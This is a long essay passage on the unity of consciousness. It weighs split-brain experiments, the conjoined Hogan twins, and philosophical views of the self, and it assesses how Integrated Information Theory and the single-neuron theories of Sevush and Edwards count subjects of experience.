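In *Split brain* (2017), Pinto, Neville and colleagues tested two patients whose scans confirmed a complete cut. They tracked the patients' gaze with an eye tracker and had them answer by voice, with the left hand or with the right. However they answered, both patients could say whether something had appeared anywhere in their field of vision, and did much better than chance at reporting its place, tilt and identity. But they could not tell whether a shape on the left matched one on the right.

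The side on which a picture appeared still mattered. *Split-Brain* (de Haan, Corballis and colleagues, 2020) reports that one patient matched pictures better when they appeared on the left and named them much better when they appeared on the right, whichever way the patient answered. Seeing seemed to be divided but responding was not, and Pinto, Neville and colleagues concluded that the patients had one consciousness with divided perception.

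*Unifying control over the body* (Volz, Hillyard and colleagues, 2018) offered three other explanations. Deep connections that surgeons leave intact may carry rough information about location. Either hemisphere may be able to point with either arm. Patients may also have learned to pass signals between the hemispheres through their own bodies, which researchers call cross-cueing. For example, a tiny eye movement towards an object could signal its location to the other hemisphere. The paper describes a patient, L.B., who could name any number from 2 to 9 that flashed on his left side, but took longer for larger numbers. He admitted that he counted silently until a number "stood out".

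Pinto's group answered that patients have little need for such tricks in everyday life, because they can move their eyes to show both hemispheres everything. The group also estimated that cues carry about 1 bit, too little for most of its tasks. In *Visual integration across fixation*, Pinto, Villa and colleagues (2023) retested one patient, D.D.C., who judged whether two shapes, visible for 0.12 seconds, were the same. He did better than chance when both shapes were on one side, but was guessing when they were on opposite sides. Yet he was highly confident on 52 percent of the opposite-side trials, compared with 21 percent of the same-side trials, and remarked that the opposite-side trials were easier.

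In a second experiment, D.D.C. saw a square or a circle and, after a pause, a question mark or an X on the same or the opposite side. The question mark meant he should choose the shape he had seen, and the X meant he should choose the X. He could do this even when the two appeared on different sides, which Pinto, Villa and colleagues attribute to a slow, conscious process that remains unified. But telling a square from a circle takes only 1 bit, the amount they accept a cue can carry, so the experiment doesn't rule out cross-cueing between two separate minds.

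### One centimetre of fibres

Bekir, Hopf and colleagues (2025), in *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*, studied four newer patients. Surgeons had cut the whole corpus callosum in three of them, but had left about a centimetre at the back in B.T. That part mainly connects visual areas, so the researchers expected B.T. to transfer what he saw between hemispheres, but not what he felt.

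| | B.T. | N.R. | T.J. | L.J. |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extent of the cut | About 1 cm left | Complete | Complete | Complete |
| Months since surgery | 70–87 | 6 | 34 | 26 |
| Counted fingers shown on the left | 4 of 4 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 3 | Not tested |
| Located a touch using the same hand | 10 of 10 | 7 of 8 | 26 of 26 | 3 of 4 |
| Located a touch using the other hand | 10 of 10 | 3 of 8 | 4 of 30 | 0 of 3 |
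| Named objects held in the left hand | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 1 | 1 of 5 |

B.T. performed as if he had never had the operation. T.J. insisted that she felt nothing when she held an object in her left hand, although she could accurately locate touches on that hand with its thumb. She also failed to arrange blocks with her right hand and blamed her eyesight, but then did well with her left.

These results fit the classic picture better than Pinto's. Bekir and colleagues think cross-cueing may explain the difference, but the tests also differed. Counting fingers out loud requires more than noticing that something is there, and nobody checked whether the patients could show the number with their left hands. There were few trials, and B.T. is one person. Some other patients with a similar remnant had partial deficits when tested within months of surgery, so B.T.'s brain may have reorganised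 over six years. His remnant may also have been larger than theirs. Sperry had already cited experiments in which animals needed only a centimetre of the band to combine information from both sides.

Brain scans give similar evidence. In *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers*, Santander, Bekir and colleagues (2025) found that only complete cuts broadly disrupted the usual coordination of activity between the hemispheres. But a Cognitive Neuroscience Society meeting abstract notes that some networks for sensation and movement still looked integrated after a complete cut, even though the patients' behaviour showed disconnection. The researchers scanned eight patients, six with complete cuts, at rest and while they watched a film, to see whether shared input could produce this apparent integration. If it does, activity in the two hemispheres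 can match without either influencing the other.

The university's announcement, *New findings in split-brain science* (Fernandez, 2025), is subtitled "Even minimal fiber connections can unify consciousness". Bekir and colleagues make the weaker claim of functional unity, by which they mean the absence of the usual deficits on their tests. That absence doesn't establish how many subjects a patient's brain contains.

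### Two subjects, one, or something between

The review by de Haan and colleagues is unusual in having authors from both sides of the debate, including Pinto, Bayne and Schechter. They agree that the evidence does not yet settle whether a divided brain has one first-person perspective or two, and each view leaves something unexplained.

Sperry and Schechter think there are two subjects, which would explain why patients can't compare the two sides. It is harder to explain why patients behave normally, say they feel unchanged, and show no sign of a frustrated second person inside. This may be partly because the hemispheres share a body and a past, and emotions spread between them through the brainstem. Neither hemisphere would notice a missing half, just as nobody sees a gap behind their own head. De Haan and colleagues also mention the worry that two minds after surgery imply two connected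 minds before it. Supporters of IIT can deny this, because under its exclusion rule the hemispheres of an intact brain are not subjects.

If only the speaking hemisphere is conscious, there is still a single subject, but the right hemisphere would then have to understand words, recognise faces and object to wrong answers without any experience. Pinto's group thinks that one subject sees both sides of the visual field. The man who drew a dollar sign and denied seeing one is a problem for this view. De Haan and colleagues suggest that patients who said they saw "nothing" may have meant that they could not identify or name what was there.

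Pinto's group also has to explain how one subject can see two shapes clearly yet be unable to compare them. Victor Lamme, who belongs to the group, thinks people often experience more than they can make use of. When people with intact brains keep track of several moving objects, for example, each hemisphere follows only those in its own half of the visual field, yet people seem to see all of them together. This makes the one-subject reading possible, but it doesn't explain what, if not an exchange of information, makes the two halves of the scene one person's experience.

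Bayne has proposed that a patient has one stream of consciousness that switches between hemispheres as attention moves. This would explain why patients in the classic tests report one side at a time. Sperry suspected that something similar sometimes happened when a patient became absorbed in a task for one hemisphere, but he found that the two could often work at once, even on conflicting tasks. Volz and colleagues cite an experiment in which patients found a target about twice as fast when the display covered both sides of their visual field instead of one, while people with intact brains gained nothing. If Bayne replied that such searching is unconscious, the right hemisphere's other performances might be unconscious too, and they would no longer be good evidence that it ever has experiences.

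A patient's consciousness might also be partly unified. Suppose a patient sees the dollar sign on one side and the question mark on the other, and finds the experiment funny. The amusement might be joined to each sight, while the two sights are not joined to each other. Susan Hurley took this kind of case seriously, and it fits the surgery well, which divides the cortex but not the brainstem. But the patient might instead have two similar feelings of amusement, one in each hemisphere, with a common cause. It is hard to think of anything the patient could say or do that would distinguish the two cases.

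Thomas Nagel argued in 1971 that split-brain patients do not have any whole number of minds, because they are too well coordinated for two and too disconnected for one. He suspected that the ordinary idea of a single mind assumes an integration that everyone has only to some degree. This view is reasonable if we define minds by what their parts can do together. It is much harder to accept for experience, because it seems that either there is something it is like to see both symbols at once or there isn't.

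### What the data mean for IIT

In IIT, each subject corresponds to a complex, and no neuron can belong to two complexes. A brain must therefore contain a whole number of subjects, and two subjects cannot share an experience such as amusement. De Haan and colleagues say that the theory predicts two subjects in a split-brain patient, because each hemisphere is far better connected internally than to the other.

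How many subjects remain after a partial cut depends on the strength of the remaining link between the hemispheres. Suppose each hemisphere alone has a φ_s of 6, and after the cut the brain's weakest connection is the link between them, so that link sets the φ_s of the whole brain. If the intact link would contribute 40, and its contribution shrinks in proportion to the fibres that surgeons cut, then cutting 84 percent leaves the whole brain with a φ_s of 6.4. That is higher than either hemisphere's, so there is one subject. Cutting 86 percent lowers it to 5.6, which leaves two subjects.

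These numbers are made up, since nobody has calculated φ_s for a hemisphere, but they show that IIT is compatible with one subject in B.T. and two in T.J. The patients' test scores don't confirm the theory's threshold. Bekir and colleagues also suggest a threshold, but theirs is for how much connection a brain needs to reorganise. Under IIT, one subject could become two without any change in behaviour.

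For the same reason, Pinto's results are weaker evidence against IIT than they might seem. *Conscious unity, split perception* (2017) presents them as a serious challenge to both IIT and the workspace theory, because one conscious agent seems to survive a complete cut. But IIT does not imply that whatever acts as one agent is one subject, and two well-coordinated subjects could give the same answers. The results would count against IIT only if there were good evidence both that each patient had one experience and that the remaining deep connections were too weak to support it.

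De Haan and colleagues propose a better test. A patient would choose one of four options and indicate the choice by imagining a particular activity, while a scanner read the choice from each hemisphere separately. Two independent choosers would agree on about 10 of 40 trials. A result near 10 would be strong evidence of two decision-makers. More frequent agreement would be harder to interpret, because the hemispheres could have the same preferences or exchange cues.

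### Krista and Tatiana Hogan

Tononi and Koch imagined engineers connecting two people's brains. The nearest real case is Krista and Tatiana Hogan, twins from British Columbia who were born in 2006 joined at the head. Scans show a bridge of tissue between their thalami, the structures deep in the brain that pass most signals from the senses to the cortex. Susan Dominus reported in The New York Times Magazine in 2011 that when the twins were two, their neurosurgeon, Douglas Cochrane, flashed a light into one girl's eyes and recorded a response over the visual areas of the other, whose eyes were covered.

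The link between the brains is therefore well documented, and some signals clearly cross it, but the evidence that the girls share experiences is mostly anecdotal. Their family told Dominus that one would laugh at pictures on a television that only the other could see, and that Tatiana, who dislikes ketchup, tried to scrape it off her own tongue when Krista was eating it. A later television documentary reported that each could control some of the other's limbs. No published experiment seems to have tested whether one twin can reliably name a picture that only the other can see. The electrical response doesn't settle this, because much of the activity in the visual cortex is unconscious.

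Even if the anecdotes are accurate, they don't show that the twins share a single experience. When Krista eats ketchup, signals from her tongue might cause one experience of taste in her and another in Tatiana, as one loudspeaker causes a separate experience in each person in a room. The twins' different reactions favour this description, because if how much someone likes a taste is part of the experience, then a pleasant taste and an unpleasant one are two experiences. Someone who believes in shared experience could answer that the twins share the taste and differ only in their reactions to it.

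William James would have denied that one feeling could belong to two minds, and IIT also rules it out. If each twin has her own complex, the complexes cannot overlap, though the bridge could carry signals to both. If the two brains together had a higher φ_s than either alone, there would be one subject, however differently the girls talked. As with split-brain patients, nobody can calculate which is true. The twins' separate conversations and preferences make two subjects more plausible, but a report that they shared a taste could not establish that they had one experience rather than two similar ones.

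### The subject, the body and the life story

Dominus was watching the girls draw, each with one sheet of paper, when Krista announced, "I have two pieces of paper." The remark is puzzling partly because people use "I" for several things. One is the subject, whoever is having the experience. Another is the body and agent that the brain represents as "me", including which limbs are mine and which movements I am making. A third is the person in a life story, with a name, a past and plans.

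A person can lose one aspect of the self and keep others. According to Schechter, some patients complain after surgery that the left hand unbuttons a shirt while they are trying to button it. They know that the hand is theirs but don't feel in control of it, so the sense of owning a body part is separate from the sense of controlling it. People with severe amnesia may lose most of their life story and still see a room from one place. Gazzaniga's patient kept a coherent story when explaining the shovel but got the facts wrong.

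David Hume looked for the self in his own experience and reported in 1739 that he found only particular perceptions, such as heat, cold, love or pain. He concluded that a person is a bundle of perceptions, with no further thing that has them. His search is evidence against a self that appears in experience as a separate, unchanging item. It is weaker evidence against a subject that merely has the experiences, since we would not expect to find it among them. In a 1740 appendix, Hume admitted that he could not explain what unites the perceptions in a bundle, a question that theories of integration try to answer.

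In *Consciousness Explained* (1991), Daniel Dennett proposed that many processes in the brain interpret sensory input in parallel and keep revising one another's results, like drafts of an article that never has a final version. He denied that there is any one place or moment in the brain where everything comes together for a viewer. In one experiment he used as an example, a red spot appears for 150 milliseconds and, 50 milliseconds after it disappears, a green one appears nearby. People see one spot that moves and turns green on the way, although the brain has no information about the green spot until it appears.

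Perhaps the brain delays the experience until it has filled in the movement, or perhaps people first see two separate spots and at once misremember them. Dennett held that there is no fact about which is true, because both descriptions predict the same reports and behaviour. He thought of the self in a similar way, as a "center of narrative gravity". An object's centre of gravity is useful for predicting how the object will fall, but it isn't one of the object's parts. Likewise, the self would be the central character in a person's stories. If he is right, there may be no exact number of selves in a split-brain patient, just as there may be no exact number of plots in a novel.

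Thomas Metzinger, in *Being No One* (2003), put less weight on stories and more on the body. He argued that nobody has ever been or had a self. The brain contains a model of the whole organism, and people cannot recognise it as a model, so they take its content to be themselves. In 2007, he and his colleagues showed how easily the model can shift. Participants watched a live image of their own backs, two metres ahead, while an experimenter stroked their real backs. When the strokes they saw and felt matched, many felt as if the body in front was theirs. Afterwards, when they tried to return blindfolded to where they had been standing, they ended up too close to where the image had been.

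The usual objection is that an illusion still needs someone to have it. If it falsely seems to the woman that she is one unchanging person, some subject must be having that experience. This is a good argument for a bare subject, but Metzinger can accept most of it, because he denies only that there is a self of the kind the model represents. An organism can have a false model of itself without containing a separate thing that is deceived.

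The objection is stronger when the supposed illusion is unity itself. If the woman seems to see her brother's face and hear his voice in one experience, that seeming already includes both, so it doesn't help to say that they only seem to be together. But people can believe that their experience is unified when it isn't. D.D.C. was confident that he was comparing shapes that he could not compare. De Haan (2021) argues more generally in *Singularity and consciousness* that a feeling of being one can coexist with several separate experiences, and may arise only when the whole organism has to respond coherently. The objection therefore shows that any experience of unity has a subject, but not that everyone who claims to have such an experience does.

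IIT is a theory of what it takes to be a subject of experience, with or without a sense of self. Albantakis and colleagues do not list a sense of self among the essential properties of experience. A complex is a subject whether or not it represents itself as a particular someone, so a person who briefly loses all sense of self, or a newborn with no life story, could still have a point of view. Conversely, a system could produce a detailed life story in the first person and contain no complex of any size.

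Schechter separates the two questions for split-brain patients. She argues that each hemisphere supports its own subject, with its own perspective, but that the two subjects together make up one person. Neither subject recognises the other or can tell itself apart from it, and when either thinks "I", the thought is about the one human being whose body they share. If she is right, a person saying "I" is no evidence that their head contains only one subject.

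## The rival view that single neurons are conscious

Schechter thinks one human head can contain two subjects, while Steven Sevush and Jonathan Edwards think it contains thousands or millions. On their view, when the woman sees and hears her brother, many of her neurons each have the whole experience separately. Because these neurons act together, she behaves as if she had one mind.

In 1890, William James described the theory that every brain cell has its own consciousness, "which no other cell knows anything about". He also considered whether a single master cell holds a person's whole experience, but knew of no evidence for such a centre in the brain. Sevush thinks James overlooked the possibility that many cells each hold the same whole experience at once.

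### Two versions

Sevush and Edwards reached the view independently in about 2000. According to Edwards and Somov's *The Case for Conscious Experience Being in Individual Neurons* (2023), both men started from the observation that the only place they could find in the brain where large numbers of signals come together was in the dendrites, the branching fibres on which each neuron receives its inputs. Edwards is a retired biomedical scientist who worked on the immune system, and Pavel Somov is a psychologist.

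In Sevush's version every neuron is conscious, but most have only simple experiences that cannot directly affect what a person does. Rich experiences belong to certain pyramidal neurons in the lateral prefrontal cortex, at the side of the front of the brain. He places experiences that people can put into words on the left side, which connects strongly to a neighbouring area that handles grammatical speech. He presents this as a hypothesis that fits the data and developed it into a book, *The Single-Neuron Theory* (2016).

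In *Is Consciousness Only a Property of Individual Cells?* (2005), Edwards suggests that every neuron has a version of our consciousness, or at least some form of sentience, because it is unlikely that only one particular neuron is conscious. He and Somov call this the only plausible explanation within current physics and biology. They expect thousands or millions of neurons to have the full sense of being a person, while others get "hum-drum versions". In *Why neither brains nor computers can be conscious, but cells might be* (2006), Edwards adds that single cells do not think, and that each is a separate observer with no larger observer beyond them.

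Their shared argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A unified experience needs all its content to be present together in one physical event.
2. Signals in different neurons belong to different events.
3. The inputs to one neuron meet in its dendrites and act together there.
4. A neuron can receive enough inputs, of enough kinds, for a whole experience.
5. So each unified experience occurs within a single neuron.
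6. Many neurons with similar inputs could produce coherent behaviour, which explains why a person seems to have one mind.

### Must an experience happen in one place?

Edwards and Somov separate two claims about unity. They accept that each experience combines enough information to make up a scene, but they think we have no evidence beyond intuition that a brain has only one such experience at a time. This distinction answers a complaint by Gustav Bernroider (2023), made in one of several reviews published alongside the article. Somov calls the singleness of a person's consciousness an illusion, and Bernroider objects that this "illusion" is exactly what we mean by conscious experience. But Somov can grant that each experience is unified and still deny that a brain has only one at a time.

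The premise that a unified experience needs a single event comes from James's point about muscle fibres and their tendon. On this view, signals are together only if they act jointly on something. Edwards and Somov argue that the electrical field across the cortex fails this test, because the potentials on the two sides of one brain are no more unified than the potentials in the brains of two people embracing. They think a network fails too, because its cells act in sequence (A affects B, which then affects C), and they cite Blackmon's argument that events in a sequence cannot also be one event.

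Supporters of IIT can accept James's point but deny that the joint effect has to fall on a single receiver. In the pair of units that copy each other, neither unit combines signals, since each has only one input. Yet the pair is integrated, because every cut reduces its power over itself.

The argument from sequence is weaker than it looks, because experiences last for some time. Sevush cites measurements in which a picture produced activity at the back of the cortex after 56 milliseconds and in the lateral prefrontal cortex after 80. If an experience lasts about a tenth of a second, as Tononi and Koch think, signals could travel between these two areas about four times during it. Someone who thinks an experience is an event spread over time can regard all these trips as parts of it.

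### Binding inside the cell

A neuron also works in sequence. The main dendrite of the cells that Sevush favours rises about 1.3 millimetres from the cell body towards the cortical surface. Groups of branches at different heights combine their own inputs before they affect one another. Strong input at the top sends a pulse of calcium down to the cell body, and when the cell fires, a pulse of sodium travels back up. If the input and the firing occur within a few milliseconds of each other, the upward pulse makes the downward one easier to trigger. Brain Inspired's *BI 138 Matthew Larkum* links such detection of coincidences to perception and even wakefulness. This makes dendrites important, but it also makes a neuron look like a small network. Edwards and Somov allow that some inputs may combine branch by branch. If working in sequence prevents a network from having a single experience, it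 should prevent a neuron from having one too.

James had pointed out that a cell is a compound of molecules, and so "no more a unit, materially considered, than the total brain". Sevush concedes that his theory still needs a mechanism for binding within the neuron, and claims only that it moves the search for one to a smaller place. Bernroider makes the same criticism of Edwards and Somov.

Both versions draw on quantum physics for the missing mechanism. Sevush speculates about entanglement, in which separated particles share one physical state that can't be described particle by particle. If an entangled event spread through part of a dendritic tree, its form might reflect the pattern of inputs there. The experience would then belong to that event, so a brain would contain even more experiences than neurons. Following the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead, Sevush also suggests that every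 quantum event has a subjective side. This avoids the combination question because no small experiences have to combine, but the neuron would then only contain the subjects and not be one itself.

Edwards and Somov think entanglement between the signals would be harmful because it would reduce the information they carry. Two independent on-off signals carry 2 bits, but two that always match carry only 1. They propose instead that a vibration, something like a sound wave, extends through the whole dendritic tree. Physics can treat such a vibration as a single indivisible unit. An electrical signal can make a quartz crystal vibrate because of how its charges are arranged, and synaptic potentials might act on a dendrite's internal skeleton in a similar way. The vibration would respond to the whole pattern of signals at once and would itself be the subject, which they describe as the hearer rather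 than something heard.

Nobody has shown that neurons contain a vibration of this kind, and Edwards and Somov call its existence speculation. They cite research on vibrations in microtubules, the protein tubes of a cell's skeleton. Another reviewer, Armando Aranda-Anzaldo, points out that this research is about how anaesthetics work, and that the researchers themselves consider theories linking microtubules to consciousness controversial. Louis Irwin adds that all neurons have microtubules, and that no credible evidence shows that they directly affect a neuron's electrical activity. If every neuron is conscious, it is no problem that they all have microtubules, but it would be a problem if microtubules had no influence on firing, because a vibration that never altered a cell's firing could not affect anything the woman says about her experience.

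It is also hard to rule out a receiver larger than a neuron. Chris Rourk claims to have found one. He proposes that electrons tunnel between certain neurons deep in the brain through ferritin, a protein that stores iron, and that these neurons integrate signals from much of the cortex. Tests on preserved human tissue gave evidence of the tunnelling, but they cannot show that it unites signals in a living brain. Rourk's proposal is at roughly the same stage as the one about vibration in the dendrites, so neither is a strong reason to prefer one scale over the other.

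### Is there room for a whole scene?

Sevush estimates that a human pyramidal neuron has 20,000 to 40,000 synapses. If only 0.1 percent of 40,000 took part in an experience, and each was either on or off, those 40 synapses could form about a trillion (2⁴⁰) patterns. Sevush also cites the biologist Erhard Bieberich, who proposed a similar theory in 2002 and calculated that one neuron could process 5 megabytes a second. An earlier version of Sevush's paper gives the full calculation. Five thousand synapses each deliver a byte 50 times a second, for a total of 250,000 bytes a second, which reaches 5 megabytes only if one assumes twentyfold compression.

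A trillion patterns amount to 40 bits, fewer than the 56 or so needed to specify twelve letters from an alphabet of 26, as in Sperling's grid. Edwards and Somov rely on a larger figure, the neuroscientist Horace Barlow's estimate that an experience draws on about 1,000 signals. A pyramidal neuron, with up to 50,000 inputs, could receive that many. But Barlow based his estimate partly on how much people can retrieve from short-term memory, so it may be too low if people experience more than they can report, as Ned Block and Victor Lamme believe. Edwards and Somov also say that an experience needs no more signals than an optic nerve carries, but an optic nerve has about a million fibres, far more than the number of inputs to any pyramidal neuron.

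The reviewer Anthony Trewavas objects that a thousand signals cannot be enough because a large English dictionary has half a million words. But he confuses what someone knows with what they experience at one moment. Nineteen on-off signals can pick out one word from 524,288. A picture needs more signals, and even a black-and-white image of 200 by 200 dots would use 40,000 on-off synapses. Whether one neuron has enough capacity therefore depends on how detailed the woman's experience of her brother is, which nobody knows.

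### Does any neuron receive everything?

A conscious neuron would need varied inputs as well as enough of them, since inputs that all concerned colour, for example, would not be sufficient. Sevush chose the lateral prefrontal cortex because it receives signals related to sight, hearing, touch, taste, smell, emotion and memory. Researchers recording from single neurons there have found some that respond to combinations of sight and sound, to sight, sound and touch together, or to what an object is and where it is. Nobody has found one that responds to every kind of content, as Sevush admits. He also has to assume that incoming fibres keep their relative positions, so that a pattern across many cells reappears across the branches of one, and he found little data on this.

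Brain damage should help test the theory. If the relevant cells are all in the lateral prefrontal cortex, destroying this region on both sides should end the kind of consciousness we usually mean. Phineas Gage, a railway worker, survived severe damage to the front of his brain in 1848 and remained conscious, as have others since. Sevush replies that none of them lost the whole region, and that the remaining cells could each still have a complete experience. Patients who lost the whole region on both sides to disease or lack of oxygen have been vegetative, but they also had extensive damage elsewhere. Sevush accepts that these cases don't settle the matter and that researchers need a patient who has lost only this region.

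There is also evidence against placing consciousness in the front of the brain. In *Neural correlates of consciousness*, Koch, Massimini and colleagues (2016) place the activity most closely tied to experience mainly at the back of the cortex. Koch and his co-author Tononi support IIT, but neutral teams ran the Cogitate experiment, which creates a similar difficulty. Prefrontal signals gave no information about which way a face was turned, although participants could see it plainly. If thousands of prefrontal neurons each had the whole experience, one would expect some of their signals to reflect the direction. Sevush's theory might survive because electrodes mostly record the firing of cells, and the pattern that matters in his theory is in their dendrites. The evidence is less of a problem for Edwards, since he does not tie consciousness to the prefrontal cortex.

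Trewavas argues that if one dendritic tree were enough for consciousness, brains would not need to be large, and damage to different areas would not have such different effects. He also asks how one tree could integrate information from two eyes. Supporters can answer that a neuron needs the rest of the brain to prepare its inputs. Losing an area that processes colour would remove colour from the signals reaching every conscious cell. Signals from the two eyes can converge on one cell in the visual cortex.

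Irwin describes cells in the temporal lobe, at the side of the brain, that fire when a person sees a particular celebrity, even in different clothes. He argues that if each scene had its own neuron, a lifetime of landscapes would need more than the brain's 86 billion neurons. This is a good objection to "grandmother cells", which are each permanently attached to one content. But Sevush says that his neurons change their experiences as their inputs change, so one cell could experience a different landscape every second. A cell that fires for a celebrity shows that many signals can converge on one neuron, but not that the neuron sees anyone. The recording contains only the cell's output, which reveals little about the rest of the scene. Irwin also asks a harder question, which is whether one cell experiences the whole landscape or different cells experience the tree, the hills and the sky.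 Edwards and Somov say that cells differ in how much they receive, but give no way to tell which receive enough.

### How many observers could act as one person

Sevush first supposed that the conscious neurons all send out much the same message, and that together these messages are strong enough to control behaviour. He compares the neurons to a crowd watching fireworks, whose combined "ooh" can be heard from far away when one person's could not. He also compares them to the thousands of people who played Garry Kasparov at chess over the internet in 1999, choosing each move by vote. Kasparov seemed to face one strong opponent, because the vote removed individual blunders.

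According to Sevush, an outvoted neuron would not be surprised by what the person does next. It experiences only what reaches its dendrites, and its own output does not return to them directly, so it learns the group's decision and takes it for its own. This explains the lack of conflict, but it also implies that a neuron's feeling of having chosen is no guide to what it contributed.

The added-up message also loses detail. A nerve fibre carries at most a few hundred bits a second, far less than the dendrites receive. In the later version, Sevush therefore supposes that cells with the same conscious pattern respond differently, because their other inputs differ. The information then lies in which cells fire. With 100 cells, 50 of them firing, there are about 10²⁹ possible selections. (Sevush gives a figure of 4 trillion, which is a miscalculation.)

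Edwards and Somov use a similar idea. They imagine 160,000 marines on a field, each with a white banner. Each marine has learned whether to raise the banner when an officer asks who the president is. When the officer asks, the banners form the face of Joe Biden, seen from a plane overhead. No marine could give this answer alone, and nobody has to control the others.

The example of the marines shows that the account of behaviour answers an objection to the single-neuron view but is not evidence for it. Each marine needs to hear the question, but none needs to see the face or know there is one. The same display would appear if every marine were a machine. Neurons could likewise produce a coherent description of the brother without any of them having the experience described.

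### Which neuron am I?

If a woman asks which of her neurons she is, thousands of cells may have that thought at once. Edwards and Somov say that each would have a sense of being her. They think a person is a "self-story" that a colony of cells tells to a colony of cells. They argue that nobody feels multiple because the brain cannot represent its own internal layout, so a cell receives no signal that there is another subject beside it. On their view, a cell believes it is the only one because other cells send it that message.

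This is at least consistent. Each cell has its own experience, but all their thoughts about "me" are about one human being with one body and one past, much as Schechter says of the two hemispheres. It also deals with Andrzej Brodziak's objection that self-awareness belongs to the whole person because it involves an image of oneself in the world, and a cell cannot recognise itself in a mirror. Brodziak's point is about the self, whereas Edwards and Somov mainly make a claim about subjects of experience.

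Aranda-Anzaldo finds it contradictory that cells should have experiences while memory belongs only to the colony of cells. This is odd but not contradictory, because a neuron could experience a childhood memory that other cells send it without storing that memory itself. The neuron would then have no reliable record of its own earlier experiences, only of the person's. Edwards asks in *Modern Monads* (2023) whether a perceiving "me" lasts at all or is one of a series of brief events.

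Supporters of this view leave one of its practical consequences open. Edwards applies rights and responsibilities to the colony, which makes sense for responsibility because only the colony acts. But if a million neurons each feel the pain of a burn, a million subjects are in pain, even if the law treats them as one person.

IIT implies that cutting the corpus callosum, as in split-brain patients, can turn one subject into two. On the single-neuron view, there were many subjects all along, and the operation only gives two groups of them different inputs. The philosopher Roland Puccetti proposed in 1973 that the hemispheres are separately conscious even before surgery, and Sevush cites him and extends the idea to single cells.

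### What would test it?

Sevush predicts that researchers will find prefrontal neurons that each receive every kind of content, and groups of these neurons that share similar patterns of input. He also predicts that a complete loss of the prefrontal region would end the relevant kind of consciousness. He rightly says that a determined but unsuccessful search for such neurons would count against his view. Finding them would support it much less than he thinks, because supporters of the workspace theory also expect prefrontal neurons to receive information from all over the brain.

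Edwards predicted that computation inside cells would have non-digital features, and said that evidence for this already existed. But neurons could compute in that way without being conscious. The reviewers Per Olav Folgerø and Christer Johansson ask for tests that would distinguish the single-neuron view from the workspace theory and IIT, and question whether integrating information is sufficient for consciousness. Aranda-Anzaldo considers the hypothesis untestable. That criticism is too strong for Sevush's anatomical claims, but fair for the claim that the cells he describes would each have an experience. The cells jointly produce one report, so a person's report cannot show whether one cell or all of them had the experience.

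### Is every living cell sentient?

The psychologist Arthur Reber, the plant biologist František Baluška and their colleagues make a broader claim, which they call the cellular basis of consciousness. In *The CBC theory and its entailments*, Reber, Miller and colleagues (2023) hold that all living things, and only living things, are conscious. They find it inconceivable that simple genetic mechanisms could let bacteria learn, remember, find their way, make decisions and cooperate without sentience. They also argue that anyone who thinks consciousness began later, for example with birds, has to explain how it arose in the offspring of creatures that had none.

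Daniel Dennett and the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio have both raised objections. Dennett speaks of "competence without comprehension", and Damasio accepts that bacteria behave in remarkable ways but denies that this is true consciousness. Reber and colleagues reply that Damasio's disagreement is only about labels. They deliberately use "sentience", "cognition" and "consciousness" as loose synonyms, but this obscures the question at issue, because someone can agree that a bacterium learns and still ask whether there is anything it is like to be one. Biologists can also explain some of these abilities, such as the short chemical memory that helps a bacterium find food, without mentioning experience.

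The argument about origins does not favour cells either. Reber and colleagues admit they must explain how the first sentient cell came from chemicals that felt nothing. They expect the answer to involve the cell's membrane, skeleton and exchange of molecules with its surroundings, but they don't say why these should produce experience.

Reber and colleagues also differ from the single-neuron view in how they explain a human mind, which they describe as an aggregation of cellular consciousnesses. For Sevush and Edwards, a single neuron in the woman's brain already experiences the whole scene, so no experiences need to be combined. James attacked aggregation theories because a trillion cells that each feel something do not amount to one further experience. Reber and colleagues say that cells must recognise one another as sentient to cooperate, but cooperation among subjects doesn't merge them.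 Edwards also doubts that being a living organism has anything to do with being a subject.

Reber and colleagues argue that IIT would make a beaker of sand conscious when someone shakes it, because the grains interact as they sort themselves by size. They say it would also make a camera conscious once engineers connected it to the sensors and feedback systems of a self-driving car. But a complex in IIT needs more than interaction. Every cut through the sand would have to reduce its power over itself, and the beaker would need a higher φ_s than any smaller set of its parts. The camera would exchange signals with the car's computer through a few narrow channels, which are easy to cut. Aaronson's grid is a much better example, because Tononi accepts that a grid could be conscious.

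Reber and colleagues also propose amending IIT by treating its requirements as necessary but not sufficient, and also requiring a membrane, a cell-wide system for assessing information, and memory. This would exclude sand, cameras and grids. But they start by assuming that cells are conscious, then infer the extra requirements from what cells have. Someone who thought only brains were conscious could add a requirement for synapses in the same way.

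### A lone neuron in IIT

Trewavas, who prefers IIT, suggests that Edwards and Somov could cite the theory in their support, because it allows a single cell to be conscious. But IIT allows this only under conditions that rule out most of what they claim.

Under the exclusion postulate, a neuron inside the woman's main complex contributes to her experience but has none of its own. A neuron outside every larger complex might be a subject. If its next state depends only on signals from elsewhere, it has no intrinsic information, like the photodiode. If it keeps its own state nine times in ten regardless of its inputs, its φ_s is 0.9 × log₂(0.9 / 0.5), or about 0.76 ibits, under the 2023 formula and about 0.15 ibits under the 2026 revision, so it would be a subject. But a single on-off unit can specify only one distinction, so its experience would contain nothing like a face or a voice.

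Treating the neuron's branches or synapses as the units could give a richer structure. The pulse that travels back up the dendrites would then be essential, because without signals in both directions φ_s would be 0. To be a subject in a working brain, the dendritic tree would also have to be more integrated than every larger set of cells that includes it. A lone cell can score higher than a group in small models, so the formulas allow this, but nobody has done the calculation for a real neuron.

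Even a favourable result would not support Edwards's account of experience. He holds that an experience is the effect of incoming signals on whatever receives them, and he suggests that a neuron could in theory move from one brain to another and experience a different story. IIT treats signals from outside a complex as background and counts only the causes and effects within it. If someone removed one of the woman's neurons and a machine gave it exactly the signals it used to receive, Edwards's account implies that it could still see her brother, while IIT implies that it would have only the experience its internal causes and effects allowed, which for a single on-off unit would be almost nothing.
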